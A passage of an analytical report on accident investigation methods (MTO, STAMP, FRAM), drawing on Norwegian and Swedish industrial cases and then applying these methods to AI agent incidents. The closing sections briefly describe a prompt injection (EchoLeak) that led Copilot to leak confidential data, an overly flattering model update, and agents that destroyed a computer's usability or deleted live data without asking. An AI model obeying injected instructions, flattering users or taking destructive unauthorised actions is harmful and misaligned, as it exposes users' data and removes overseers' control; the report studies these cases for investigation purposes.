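Neither of the first two inquiries could fully explain why so many people had not followed the rules. The third used both as its starting point. Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) reports that the researchers looked at what had happened since January 2003, when Statoil became the third company to run the Snorre field since 1999. Statoil had brought the existing organisation into its own system gradually and cautiously, and the analysis concluded that it should have done so faster and more firmly. Reorganisation had left people unsure who was responsible for what while the field was very busy, and those who raised professional objections had not been listened to enough.

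This changes what the company should do. If staff simply ignored the governing documents, training and stricter checks may be enough. But if they were still working the way they had learned under earlier owners, and colleagues who saw the danger had stopped speaking up, more rules would probably make little difference. Statoil's measures addressed parts of both problems. It gave Snorre staff more training in its documents, strengthened the organisation onshore and offshore, simplified its procedures, and involved local managers more closely in operations.

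Some of the human findings reflect well on the crew. The regulator considered the commitment of those who stayed on board crucial in preventing a larger accident. World Oil's *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (2008) traces the conditions that led to the blowout to a culture of optimising business performance, and credits the crew's imagination with saving the platform. An inquiry organised around breaches of the rules is likely to undervalue that imagination, because the crew regained control partly by turning the power back on when the emergency plan called for shutting it off.

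The crew's equipment and procedures had also failed in smaller ways. SINTEF notes that it took 72 minutes to account for everyone on board. Some people had missed the evacuation alarm, possibly because the managers had cancelled an exercise earlier that day. The cement pumps had their own diesel engines and did not need the main power, but the engines drew air from under the platform, where the gas was, so the crew could not use the pumps.

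Neither of Statoil's announcements mentions MTO. SINTEF's researchers used the term years later, as a heading for underlying causes in the template they applied to compare accidents.

In January 2005 the regulator refused to let Snorre A resume full production until it had more information, as Upstream's *No go for Snorre A* (2005) reported. Production resumed in March, more than seven months before Statoil submitted the third analysis. The public prosecutor fined the company 80 million kroner, then the largest company fine in Norwegian history. One newspaper calculated that the fine equalled one day's profit after tax.

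### The fire at Hammerfest LNG

Hammerfest LNG, in the far north of Norway, liquefies natural gas for export. Five gas turbines supply its electricity. In cold weather, panels filled with hot oil warm the air entering each turbine so that ice does not form. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report of the investigation of a fire in the air intake* (2021) describes how, in September 2020, operators restarting the plant after a shutdown sent hot oil through the panels of turbine 4 to get rid of some of the excess heat in the oil system. The turbine was not running, so it drew in no air to cool the panels.

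At about 05:38 on 28 September, an operator set the oil valve to 60 per cent open, and it stayed there. Air filters with a design temperature of 70°C stood just behind the panels. From 10:03, gas detectors beside the filters sent fault messages to the control room. Nobody went to look, because the turbine was out of service and the messages seemed irrelevant. At 15:39, workers nearby saw smoke. The plant's water cannons could not properly reach the fire, and a ship that happened to be nearby eventually put it out. No one was injured.

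Equinor, as Statoil was by then called, carried out its own inquiry, and it and the regulator agreed that the filters had ignited by themselves after hours of heat. The regulator relied on simulations and fire tests that Equinor had commissioned, although two of its investigators attended the first test. In the simulations, the filters reached between 175 and 199°C, under assumptions the regulator called rather conservative. In an oven at 170°C, used filters caught fire after about 160 minutes, but new ones did not. The used filters contained a build-up of insects, which had probably lowered the filters' ignition temperature.

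The regulator and Equinor disagreed about maintenance. The plant replaced its filters every two years until 2016, then began replacing them according to their condition, but it could not show the regulator clear criteria for judging that condition. The filters at turbine 4 dated from May 2015. The regulator thought more frequent replacement would probably have reduced the number of insects, and so probably the chance of ignition. Equinor's *Investigation of the fires at Tjeldbergodden and Hammerfest now concluded* (2021) states that the replacement interval did not contribute.

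The tests give the regulator only some support, because they compared used filters with new ones. Under the old schedule, the plant would have replaced the filters in about May 2017 and May 2019. At the time of the fire they would have been more than 16 months old, with two summers' insects in them, and nobody established whether filters in that state would have ignited. The regulator's report has a section for assessing the company's inquiry, where it could have discussed the difference. But the regulator approved the report in April 2021, before Equinor announced its results, and the section reads "To be updated".

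The regulator's findings from the plant's records are more damaging than the dispute over filters. Between 2009 and 2013, staff filed at least seven reports of filter holders that had melted or deformed. The cause was the same practice of sending hot oil to a stopped turbine, on those occasions with the valve only about 10 per cent open. Staff logged the damage as repairs in the maintenance system, but no one opened a case in the separate system for following up incidents, and many of the people who operated the valve never heard about the melting. The plant's procedures did not include the practice. In the days before the fire, operators recorded each opening of the valve in the control room log but did not specifically mention it when they handed over to the next shift.

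A technical inquiry would have found the hot panels and the flammable filters, and might have recommended a device to keep the valve closed whenever the turbine was stopped. That device would have been useful, but the plant would still have been one where staff could discover a fire hazard seven times and record it as routine maintenance each time. An AI lab could make much the same mistake by recording an agent's strange behaviour only as a software bug.

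The regulator listed five nonconformities, which concerned management and control, staffing, risk analysis, filter maintenance and the emergency plan. On staffing, it found that so few engineers supported daily operations that they postponed maintenance and reclassified jobs as less critical. It had raised similar concerns in two reviews in 2019 and again in an inspection that ended four days before the fire. Equinor's *PSA's inspection report on Hammerfest LNG completed* (2020) confirms that this last inspection led to an order. The regulator already knew about one of the underlying causes, so the inquiry mainly showed how little its earlier findings had achieved. On risk analysis, the investigators thought that the plant had relied on correct documents, good training and obedience to procedures when it could have taken technical precautions, so looking at the organisation led them to recommend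 paying more attention to the equipment.

Like the Swedish regulators at Forsmark, the Norwegian investigators did not call their work MTO. The report names five of them, three specialising in process integrity, one in structures and one in logistics and emergency preparedness. None is listed as a human factors specialist. They still identified organisational causes, apparently because their instructions required them to look for underlying causes and they could build on earlier inspections. The environmental group Bellona had opened its own inquiry because it feared that the authorities would neglect organisational and cultural issues, but the regulator did better than Bellona had expected, at least on organisation.

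The regulator ordered Equinor to ensure that operators received the safety information the company already had, and to show before restarting that the plant had enough competent staff for all operating conditions. Equinor began modifying the air intakes, started training programmes for more than 180 managers at its onshore plants, and said it would recruit electrical engineers and up to 50 skilled workers. Adomaitis (2021) notes in *Equinor to Hire More Staff at Plants Hit By Fires in 2020* that unions had repeatedly asked for more staff and training at these plants. The seawater used to fight the fire had also damaged the plant extensively, and the Norwegian Petroleum Museum reports that workers had to check 22,000 components for salt and replace 180 kilometres of cable.

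### Learning from somebody else's accident

Staff at Hammerfest could have learned about the danger from an earlier fire at another company, but an inquiry's findings evidently do not always reach the people who need them. In 2015, filters on the Petrojarl Knarr, a production ship, had probably ignited in the same way. They came from the same manufacturer as Hammerfest's and had the same design temperature. Both the ship's owner and the Norwegian regulator investigated, but five years later the staff at Hammerfest had not heard of the fire.

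After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing eleven people, the regulator tried to do this more systematically. In May 2010 it set up a project team to work out what Norway should learn from the accident. According to the regulator's final report on the project (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, 2014), the team concluded that the accident was not just a problem for the companies involved, for deepwater drilling or for the United States. The team drew on the foreign inquiries as they appeared, along with Snorre A and other cases, and grouped its advice under risk management, barriers, and organisation and management.

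By 2014 the clearest results were technical. The industry had updated its drilling and well standards and acquired equipment for capping a blowout on the seabed. The regulator thought work on the reliability of blowout preventers, the large valves that are supposed to seal a well in an emergency, was too slow. It also still wanted companies to notice early signs of trouble sooner and to check what their improvement programmes had achieved. Organisational lessons may take longer partly because it is easier to confirm that a company has bought capping equipment than that its managers now listen to objections.

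### What one inquiry can establish

Single inquiries are best at explaining how something happened. For example, tests made it unlikely that the Hammerfest fire began with hot oil leaking into an air filter, which was Bellona's account. The oil does not ignite by itself below about 350°C, and it was no hotter than 260°C. New filter material sprayed with oil also did not catch fire in an oven. The investigators concluded that the filters burned first and that the heat then broke the pipes, releasing oil into the fire, but they wrote that they could not determine the exact course of events. Investigators also depend on what people write down at the time. Statoil had not required timed entries in the emergency log on Snorre A, which made that night's events harder to reconstruct.

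A single inquiry can show little about how common a cause is. The Hammerfest investigators counted reports of melted filters, but not the times operators had sent oil to a stopped turbine without anything melting, so nobody can say how dangerous the practice usually was. A second fire, at Equinor's Tjeldbergodden plant in December 2020, made it more plausible that the company's onshore plants had problems in common, but two fires are still very few. Showing a trend takes studies that pool many reports. One of these is Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Causal factors and measures relating to well control incidents on NCS* (2023). It starts from the observation that the potential for major accidents on the Norwegian shelf had fallen steadily since 2005, while the contribution from well control incidents had hardly changed, a pattern that even thorough reports on Snorre A could not have shown.

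An inquiry also ends before anyone can tell whether its recommendations work. Statoil had its next serious warning in May 2010, when it lost control of a well on another platform, Gullfaks C. Meland recounts in *Code red* that the regulator found 40 breaches in that drilling operation and concluded that the company had not learned enough from Snorre A. The failures in planning, risk assessment and management were much the same, and the company's first attempt to explain them was also similar to some extent. According to SINTEF, the regulator criticised Statoil's Gullfaks report for barely discussing management and organisation, including why staff had not carried out the required risk assessments and why managers had not noticed. The regulator ordered a further study by the research institute IRIS.

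IRIS traced many of the problems at Gullfaks to Statoil's 2007 merger with Hydro's oil and gas business, so the company that had the second incident was not quite the one that had made the improvements after Snorre A. The second incident therefore does not show that those improvements failed. They may have worked on Snorre and never been applied at Gullfaks, or the merger may have undone them. An investigator would need to have followed both platforms for years to know which.

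Hindsight is harder to correct for, because it affects which facts look important. At Hammerfest, one gas detector sent seven alarm messages in about an hour on the morning of the fire. To the operators, these looked like the result of dirty glass on a detector that was protecting a stopped turbine, but anyone who knows about the fire will read them as a warning. The regulator is probably right that a visit to the filter housing would have revealed the heat, but judging whether the operators should have gone also requires knowing how often such messages came in and meant nothing.

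The same doubt applies to organisational causes. In many companies that never have a blowout, responsibilities are unclear and objections are unwelcome, and investigators who look for such weaknesses after an accident will usually find some. One check is to examine similar units where nothing has gone wrong. Statoil did this after Snorre A and reported that it had found no comparable weaknesses elsewhere in the company. Snorre A may have been unusual, but given what happened at Gullfaks C, the reviewers may also have overlooked such weaknesses because no accident had yet drawn attention to them.

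## What pooled reports and studies of investigators show

Researchers who pool many investigation reports can count how often a cause appears, but only if the original investigators chose to record it. If those investigators usually stopped once they found a broken part, the counts will mostly reflect component failures. Pooled studies are therefore more useful when read alongside research on how investigators work, most of which relies on interviews and questionnaires.

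### Swedish nuclear events, 1995 to 1999

The largest collection comes from Sweden's nuclear plants. *Procedures as a Contributing Factor to Events* (Bento, 2002) covers five years of operation at all twelve of the country's reactors. Bento's consulting firm kept a database of the emergency shutdowns and event reports in which the interplay of people, technology and organisation had gone wrong. The firm classified each event using a list of 11 broad causes, such as "work organisation" or "procedure", and nearly 70 more specific ones. The vast majority of events had at least two contributing causes.

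| | Emergency shutdowns | Event reports |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87 | about 2,000 |
| Related to MTO | 42 | about 800 |
| Deficient procedure contributed | 13 | about 200 |

Bento used "procedure" to mean any document that staff use to plan, carry out or check a task, including work orders and diagrams. The content was deficient in 70 per cent of the procedure-related event reports. By 1998 hardly any event came from the lack of a procedure. Staff had failed to follow a procedure in 85 of the reports, but in almost 20 of those the procedure was deficient as well. An investigator who looked no further than the failure to follow the procedure would have left a deficient one in place in about a fifth of these cases.

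In almost 35 per cent of the procedure-related events, the deficiency affected more than one component. In the worst case, staff mistakenly closed eight valves during a routine test. A nuclear plant relies on its backup components not failing together, so a deficient procedure can be dangerous in the same way as the surge at Forsmark.

The figures are less useful for judging whether the plants became safer. The number of event reports fell sharply in 1998, but Bento found no clear sign that staff were doing less of the work in which mistakes happen. He thought the plants had most probably interpreted a newly published regulation as requiring fewer reports. The database also leaves out most causes outside the plant, such as a valve manufacturer's mistake, unless the plant's own quality checks should have caught them. The classification depended partly on the firm's judgement. The firm discussed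 every MTO-related event with specialists at some plants, but only selected events at others.

### Norwegian offshore reports

*The influence of interorganizational factors on offshore incidents*, a Norwegian study by Milch and Laumann, examines causes that involve more than one company. An offshore operation may include an operator, a drilling contractor, equipment suppliers and several subcontractors. Milch and Laumann reviewed 50 investigation reports from 2006 to 2016, nearly all by the Norwegian petroleum regulator. They kept the 22 in which they could identify a problem between companies and link it to the incident. Eight of these incidents could have become major accidents, including the loss of well control that IRIS studied. The other 14 mostly involved lifting or maintenance work, and seven of those 14 killed or seriously injured someone.

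Milch and Laumann coded the reports line by line, keeping close to what the investigators had written, and grouped the codes into four themes. One report could contribute to several themes.

| Problem between companies | Reports, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Failure to ensure that people had the right competence | 17 |
| Poor communication | 16 |
| Unclear roles and responsibilities | 12 |
| Inadequate quality control | 12 |

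One gas or oil leak shows how such a problem can arise without anyone being careless. The operator and a valve supplier's workshop both knew that reversing certain control valves had helped on other installations, but neither told the contractor designing a new installation, where a pipe eventually broke. The leak could have happened even if each company had passed an inquiry into its own work.

Milch and Laumann selected reports in which they could find these problems, so the counts do not show how common the problems are offshore, and they say they were not trying to measure that. Their more telling result is that investigators directly listed a problem between companies as a cause in only four of the 22 reports. In the rest, Milch and Laumann had to infer it from findings that the investigators had classified as organisational or operational.

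Milch and Laumann think MTO may be partly responsible, since it has no explicit place for relations between companies. That is plausible, but they had no similar set of reports written with another method for comparison. They also suggest that contractors' staff may hold back in interviews because they fear penalties for their employer. Although the regulator has a standard approach, some reports covered human, technical and organisational causes about equally, while many barely discussed the organisation. An AI incident can easily involve a lab, a deployer and a supplier of software tools, so investigators would probably need to examine relations between companies as well.

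The regulator had commissioned its own study of incidents that could cause an offshore installation to collapse, capsize or drift away. In *Causal relationships and measures associated with structural and maritime incidents*, Rolfsen, Haugen and colleagues (2014) analysed 30 investigations, 26 maritime and four structural. They also interviewed 44 specialists and received 41 responses to a questionnaire. For the maritime incidents, they separated triggering causes from underlying ones.

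| Type of cause | Triggering | Underlying |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 73% | 28% |
| Human | 12% | 14% |
| Organisational | none listed | 58% |
| Unclear from the report | 15% | none listed |

This gives MTO some support, because an inquiry that stopped at the trigger would usually have blamed the equipment. However, 35 per cent of the investigation reports contained no information about underlying causes, so Rolfsen and colleagues relied heavily on their own judgement for the right-hand column. They had also adopted an MTO perspective from the start, which made organisational causes easier to find. They decided against a more detailed classification because it would have made the data look more reliable than they were.

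The causes that investigations covered also depended on who carried them out. Rig owners concentrated on immediate causes, especially technical ones, while the operating companies and the regulator more often looked beyond these. Many incidents were not investigated. Companies had reported 40 structural incidents since 2000, but the researchers had investigations of only three from that period. By comparison, companies and the regulator investigated 130 oil and gas leaks in eight years. In 2010 someone found an extensive crack in a brace on a steel platform. Nobody had thought the brace critical, and there was no investigation. The researchers learned of the crack only because an interviewee mentioned it.

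Pooling the reports revealed a pattern that would have been hard to see in any single case. When an anchor line ran out uncontrolled, investigators had usually recorded a technical fault, such as a failed brake or a slipping coupling. Across the reports, 80 per cent of these incidents happened on mobile installations more than 20 years old, which suggests poor maintenance. However, many old rigs were working in Norwegian waters at the time, so the percentage means little unless we know how old the whole fleet was.

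### How investigators work

*Evaluation of incident analysis practices in the Finnish nuclear power industry* (Kettunen and Laakso, 1999) is the closest study of MTO in daily use. It draws on recorded interviews, internal instructions and investigation reports from the nuclear regulator and the two plant operators, TVO and Fortum. TVO had chosen MTO to analyse its most significant events. It had thorough written instructions, and 29 people had taken an elementary course, but only two knew the method well enough to lead an analysis.

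Even so, TVO had completed very few MTO analyses. The latest one that Kettunen and Laakso had was from June 1997. Staff considered the method heavy and the interviews "displeasing", so they used it only when they had to. One of the key people had also spent a year abroad. Many interviewees did not know whether their colleagues had followed the instructions when carrying out the analyses.

The recent reports also lacked the event and cause diagram. A manager who had taken part in most of the analyses said experts do not think in such diagrams, though he accepted that they can help a team work together and explain its findings. He may be right about experts, but without a diagram it is harder for others to check how they reached their conclusions. Interviewees already thought the results depended too much on who wrote the report. One engineer complained that reports often remained "a descriptive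 record of events" and ended with superficial measures such as more training or a changed instruction.

Fortum used a modified version of HPES, MTO's American forerunner, and had not properly documented it, but Kettunen and Laakso rated the company relatively strong at acting on its findings. The findings went to a meeting with the authority to make decisions, and Fortum checked whether the changes had worked. At TVO, the group that reviewed event reports could recommend changes but had little power over the departments that would have to make them. The choice of method may matter less than whether anyone has the authority to act on the results.

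The Swedish research is broader but less detailed. In 2010 Rollenhagen and others published *The context and habits of accident investigation practices*, a survey of 108 investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. The investigators differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as the dominant cause of accidents. They thought they had too few people for investigations, and they made little use of what their organisations already knew from risk analyses and audits. The records of melted filters at Hammerfest were neglected information of this kind.

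The student thesis *Människa – Teknik – Organisation ur ett utredningsperspektiv* examines the approach at the Swedish Accident Investigation Authority, which calls it HTO. The thesis draws on interviews with only two investigators. They liked the approach because it brought different kinds of expertise together, but they thought it lacked a structured procedure, so the quality of an investigation depended greatly on the investigator's own experience. Their complaint is much the same as the one at TVO.

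Investigation manuals also influence the findings. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, examined eight manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen. In an example from Hollnagel and Speziali, an investigator trained in root-cause analysis will tend to look for definite causes, while one who thinks in terms of layers of defence will tend to look for long-standing weaknesses. Both may be competent and honest and still explain the same accident differently.

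Finding a cause also does not guarantee that anyone will correct it. In 2010 the same three researchers published *What you find is not always what you fix*, based on interviews with 22 Swedish investigators from different fields. The interviews revealed a much wider range of reasons for the gap between causes and remedies than the cognitive and political biases that earlier research had blamed. Milch and Laumann cite this work on the influence of an investigation's scope, the team's expertise, and the available time and resources. Investigators more readily accept that a shortage of time can lead a technician to leave a valve closed than consider that it can affect their own recommendations, for example by leading them to propose a refresher course.

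### Norway's work on human factors since 2022

Petroleum Safety Authority Norway has tried to improve the human part of its investigations. It acknowledged that many reports mainly assess technical and organisational factors and give little attention to human limitations and abilities. This is consistent with the common complaint that investigators blame the operator, because saying that an operator made an error takes much less work than explaining why the action seemed reasonable at the time.

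*A Guide for Identifying Human Factors in Accident Investigations* (Winge, Kilskar and Johnsen, 2023) describes a guide that SINTEF developed in 2022 for the regulator's investigators, based on two literature reviews, group interviews with the regulator, interviews with 11 experts, and workshops. Investigators who use the guide still consider technology and organisation, but they examine each important decision or action in three steps. They describe what the person did, establish how that person understood the situation, and look for what influenced both. For the last step, the guide lists 82 possible influences in six groups, ranging from the individual and the team to the physical surroundings and the organisation.

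The second step is the most useful addition. At Hammerfest, an investigator would ask which fault messages the operators noticed, what they thought the messages meant, and what they expected to happen next. The guide also covers information that did not reach the people who needed it, such as the reports of melted filters.

Winge and colleagues considered basing the guide on HFACS, the aviation method with fixed headings. They thought it might be too complicated for the regulator's mixed teams, and noted criticism that different users often classify the same facts differently. They still recommend it as a supplement, and suggest STEP for charting the events. Their paper covers the guide's design, so it cannot show whether investigators who use the guide reach better conclusions.

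### Matching the method to the system

Hollnagel and Speziali adapted their two scales, coupling and tractability, from *Normal Accidents* (1984). In that book, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies had become so complex that accidents were bound to happen. He thought the worst combination was a complex system in which trouble spread quickly. Hollnagel and Speziali replaced complexity with tractability because "complex" can refer either to a system or to a description of it. A post office is tractable because people know how it works and can describe it simply before it changes, whereas the work in a hospital emergency department changes too fast for anyone to describe it completely.

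They started with 21 methods, removed those that overlapped or were not really accident investigation methods, and placed the remaining nine on a grid.

| | Tractable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosely coupled** | AEB, HERA, HINT, root-cause analysis | None |
| **Tightly coupled** | MTO, CREAM, the Swiss cheese model | STAMP, FRAM |

HERA classifies human errors in air traffic control, and HINT is a Japanese descendant of HPES. CREAM looks for the conditions in which people lose control of a situation. In the Swiss cheese model, an accident happens when holes in several layers of defence line up. No method is listed for loosely coupled, intractable systems because these are mostly social systems, such as universities, and have had few notable accidents.

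The body of the study therefore places MTO among the methods for tightly coupled, tractable systems. The regulator's preface differs slightly, matching MTO to incidents that are "less tightly coupled and more tractable" than a nuclear plant as a whole. The difference matters mainly in borderline cases, such as an event in which trouble spread quickly but investigators could describe the system. Someone following the body of the study would use MTO for that event, while someone following the preface might choose another method.

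To help investigators place an accident on the grid, Hollnagel and Speziali suggest six questions, which amount to the following:

1. Had something similar happened before, at this site or elsewhere in the industry?
2. Did the organisation have procedures or guidelines ready for it?
3. Did people bring the situation under control quickly?
4. Did the accident stay within one clearly defined part of the system?
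5. Were the consequences of a familiar kind?
6. Were the consequences in proportion to what started them?

Answering yes to the first three questions suggests a tractable system, and answering yes to the last three suggests a loosely coupled one. But investigators have to choose a method before they know much about the accident. On the day of the Hammerfest fire, the staff would probably have answered no to the first question, but the investigation then found the earlier damage and the similar fire on a ship. Hollnagel and Speziali accept that the answers rest on an early, informal understanding, and expect experienced investigators to cope with this. A team could also answer the questions again halfway through the investigation and change its method if the answers had changed.

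### STAMP and FRAM

Hollnagel and Speziali recommend STAMP and FRAM for intractable, tightly coupled systems because neither method relies on the usual chain of causes. Investigators cannot trace a chain backwards through an intractable system because they cannot describe the system. In a tightly coupled system, the parts affect each other too strongly for investigators to be confident that removing one link will prevent a recurrence.

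STAMP, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. The analyst identifies the limits the system must stay within and asks who or what was supposed to enforce them. A limit may be missing, or the people responsible may not know about it or may fail to enforce it. At the invented chemical plant, one limit would be that a standby pump must always have water available. Management, the supervisor and the control room all had some responsibility for this, but the panel light in the control room showed only that the pump had power. The analyst would conclude that the control room had no feedback about what it was supposed to control. This finding is more general than the finding that a valve was closed, and it might lead the plant to check its other panel lights.

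FRAM treats an accident as an unexpected combination of normal variations. The analyst lists what the system has to do, such as repairing a pump or signing off a job. Each of these functions has an input, an output, preconditions, resources, a time and a form of control. The analyst then looks at how each function normally varies and how the variations could reinforce one another. At the invented plant, technicians sometimes leave in a hurry and supervisors often sign at their desks. Neither habit usually does harm, because on most days either the technician isn't rushed or the supervisor checks the work in person. The analyst would look for ways to reduce the variation or notice it sooner, and would not need to call either habit an error.

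STAMP and FRAM take more effort than most incidents justify. In 2008 Hollnagel and Speziali thought STAMP was still under development and suitable only for experienced users. They wrote that FRAM was already widely used in aviation, healthcare and other fields, but Milch and Laumann report that industry rarely applies either method. One explanation they cite is that practitioners find such methods hard to use and doubt their validity. Another is that the methods do not single out an individual to blame, which is a poor reason to reject a safety method. A more reasonable complaint is that the resulting recommendations can be vague.

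Hollnagel created two of the nine methods on the grid, FRAM and CREAM. That does not make the grid wrong, but he and Speziali placed the methods by reasoning about their assumptions rather than by trying them all on the same accidents. They also expected systems to change so much within five or ten years that even STAMP and FRAM would start to become outdated.

### The objection to root causes

Hollnagel and Speziali object that correcting a root cause does not logically guarantee that an incident won't recur, since other causes can still produce the same outcome. Even if pump B always fails when the inlet valve is closed, opening the valve does not guarantee that the pump will work, because it could also have a blocked pipe or no power.

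Despite the objection, the investigators can still make the important claim that pump B would have supplied water that Thursday if its valve had been open, but they cannot conclude that the plant will never lose its cooling again once it has fitted sensors to the valves.

In practice, a company only needs to reduce the risk, and some corrections reduce it much more than others. Suppose maintenance staff could disable the standby pump in three independent ways: by leaving a valve closed, wiring the motor wrongly or fitting a seal badly. If each has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a year, the chance of at least one is about 3 per cent. A perfect valve sensor lowers this to about 2 per cent. A test run after every repair that catches nine out of ten mistakes of each kind lowers it to about 0.3 per cent. Neither measure removes "the" root cause, but the test run is clearly better because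 it reduces the risk from all three causes.

The same reasoning applies to Forsmark, where better testing of changes could have caught faults unrelated to the surge. The objection applies less to MTO than to methods for finding a single root cause, and Bento's finding that most events had at least two causes supports MTO's wider search. But Hollnagel and Speziali also criticise MTO for tending to consider causes one by one. A team that writes a separate recommendation for each cause can easily overlook a single measure that would deal with several.

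### Whether MTO reduces accidents

None of these studies shows that MTO reduces accidents. The Swedish regulator commissioned Hollnagel and Speziali's survey partly to find out how well MTO prevents recurrence compared with other methods. They could compare the methods' assumptions, but not what happened at plants that used them. They point out that there is no easy way to establish whether a method's findings are correct. Investigators rarely examine the same accident with more than one method, and when they do, they have no obvious independent standard for deciding which result is right.

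The Finnish study came closest to measuring results, although neither the regulator nor either company had a specific indicator of whether its investigations were effective. TVO, which had been carrying out root-cause analyses since 1992, used a different method, ASSET, to review 132 events from 1993 to 1997, and Kettunen and Laakso concluded that too many failures were recurring. This is discouraging but weak evidence against MTO, because TVO had seldom used the method and had trouble getting departments to act on its findings.

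Researchers have often taken the benefit of systematic methods for granted. In *Process-oriented evaluation of nine accident investigation methods*, Strömgren, Bergqvist and Andersson state that they assume such methods improve the quality and efficiency of investigations. They also observe that investigators seem to choose their methods without much thought or argument.

There is better evidence that MTO changes what investigators report. Rolfsen and colleagues write that until the early 2000s, few Norwegian companies' investigations included anything on human and organisational factors. They attribute the change to a project in which the regulator promoted MTO and had Bento analyse about ten incidents to demonstrate it. Major accident potential on the Norwegian shelf has fallen, but equipment and regulations changed over the same period, and nobody has separated the effect of MTO from the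 rest.

Serious accidents are too rare for a comparison between a few plants to show whether MTO improves safety. A better study would follow minor events at many sites that adopted MTO at different times, and count how often the same kinds of failure recurred. Reporting rules would have to stay the same throughout, because a change like the one in Sweden in 1998 could look like an improvement in safety. The study would also have to record which recommendations each site carried out, since an investigation that leads to no changes is unlikely to prevent further failures.

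## Fitting the three kinds of cause to AI agents and lab decisions

MTO assumes that investigators can tell people from equipment. At the invented chemical plant, the technician judged that a leak was more urgent than the pump, while the valve stayed where he had left it. An AI agent is like equipment in that a company builds it and can switch it off. But it also interprets instructions, reasons about what to do and chooses between options, which MTO assumes only people do. Investigators using MTO on an AI incident therefore first have to decide which category the agent belongs in.

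### Technology, actor or something else

Treating the agent as technology keeps attention on the people who can change something and makes it harder for a company to blame the model. Engineers can retrain the model, narrow its permissions or improve the software around it, but nobody can discipline it or send it to refresher training.

When equipment is involved in an incident, investigators usually ask what broke. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, point out that traditional hazard analysis works best when a failure traces back to a broken component, the system mostly behaves predictably and engineers have programmed its objectives explicitly. AI may meet none of these conditions. An agent can do harm while operating exactly as its training shaped it, and calling this a malfunction would explain as little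 as saying that a technician forgot.

If investigators treat the agent as an actor, they can adapt the Norwegian human factors guide's questions about people. They would ask what instructions and data the agent had, how it interpreted them, and what in its training or task made that interpretation likely. STEP charts already treat both people and things as actors.

Investigators have long tended to stop at operator error, and they could just as easily stop at agent error. A lab might prefer this, because a model cannot dispute the blame. The vocabulary of human causes can also mislead, since fatigue and fear of dismissal have no obvious counterpart in a model.

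The remaining option is to give agents a separate category, as Vatn and Myklebust did when they added regulation to the other three. Investigators would then have to consider the agent in every investigation, and researchers could count how often agents contributed to incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) already records something similar. It codes whether the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on the AI's output, or someone only elicited a response, and it marks borderline cases as debatable. It also rates the agent's autonomy by what happened in the event rather than by how the product is marketed.

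However, a separate category for agents would have unclear boundaries. Suppose a lab's training rewarded an agent for finishing quickly, and the agent then deleted data without asking. One team might file the cause under "agent", another under "technology", and a third under "organisation", because managers chose what to reward. A hurried team could also record "agent" as the cause and stop investigating.

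Barrett and colleagues note that an AI can be both a controller, which makes decisions about something else, and a controlled process, which people train and monitor. This suggests a compromise in which investigators chart the agent's actions as they would a person's, but look for the causes of those actions in the technology, the people and the organisation. No chain of causes should end with an action by the agent. This seems the best option, mainly because investigators' most common mistake is stopping too early, but nobody has compared the options in real investigations.

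### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. *System factors* are features of the agent that stay the same wherever it is used, such as its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools and users). For example, in April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model too flattering. OpenAI said the cause may have been a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial.

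*Contextual factors* are conditions in a particular use of the agent, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or misleading information. In one example, a customer support agent normally bases its advice on the customer's order history, but falls back on generic advice when request limits block its access to that history.

*Cognitive errors* are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts. Ezell and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has to add payments to a website. It could overlook existing code, or fail to realise that subscriptions require repeated billing. It could decide to build its own form for card details when a safer ready-made one is available, or write the code without proper error handling. They use "cognitive" only as a label for flaws observable in the agent's behaviour, and do not assume that it has a human-like mind. Cognitive errors come last in their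 chain of causes and result from system and contextual factors, so their scheme is close to the compromise above.

The framework has been tried on EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter it was a system factor. Public information did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These would be different cognitive errors and might need different remedies.

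The three groups do not line up with the three in MTO.

| MTO | Where the framework covers it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Unclear or conflicting instructions, under contextual factors | The user's workload, attention and trust in the agent |
| Technology | System factors, tools and information, and cognitive errors | Little, apart from causes specific to one field |
| Organisation | The results of some lab decisions, such as training data and system prompts | Why managers made those decisions, and under what pressure |

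One of the framework's own examples shows the gap on the human side. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris asked an agent to connect to another computer on his network. The agent went on to make changes that left the computer unusable. Shlegeris wrote that he had walked away and forgotten it was running. Ezell and colleagues cite the case to show how much tools matter, but an MTO team would also ask why an agent with that much access could keep working with nobody watching.

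Ezell and colleagues describe human-factors methods as tracing causes from organisational practices to individual errors, and they cite the organisational level of HFACS, but their own framework mostly traces causes back only as far as development and design choices. The change logs they recommend would show when a lab released a version, but not that managers had brought the date forward. The framework covers bad incentives for a model, such as feedback that rewards pleasing the user, but omits staffing and employees' incentives. The closest it comes to covering contractor oversight is its suggestion to check whether the instructions to human raters biased their feedback, since raters often work for outside firms. It does not include finding out who wrote those instructions or checked the raters' work.

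*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds a separate step for organisational decisions. Investigators would ask how the product's design affected the user's understanding of what the agent could do, and whether the organisation's routines had made over-reliance normal. These are good questions about deployers, but an MTO investigation would need to ask similar ones about the lab. It would ask who set the release date, which tests the lab skipped or cut short to meet it, who could have delayed the release, and what that person would have lost by doing so.

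### One timeline for the agent and the managers

An invented case shows how the MTO steps might work. A travel company uses an agent, built on a lab's model, to maintain its booking system. A developer wants to remove old test copies of the bookings, and the agent deletes live customer data.

| Time | Who or what acted | Event | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Lab managers | They move the release of a new model forward by three weeks | Organisational: a competitor is about to launch, and nobody has to record which tests will be lost |
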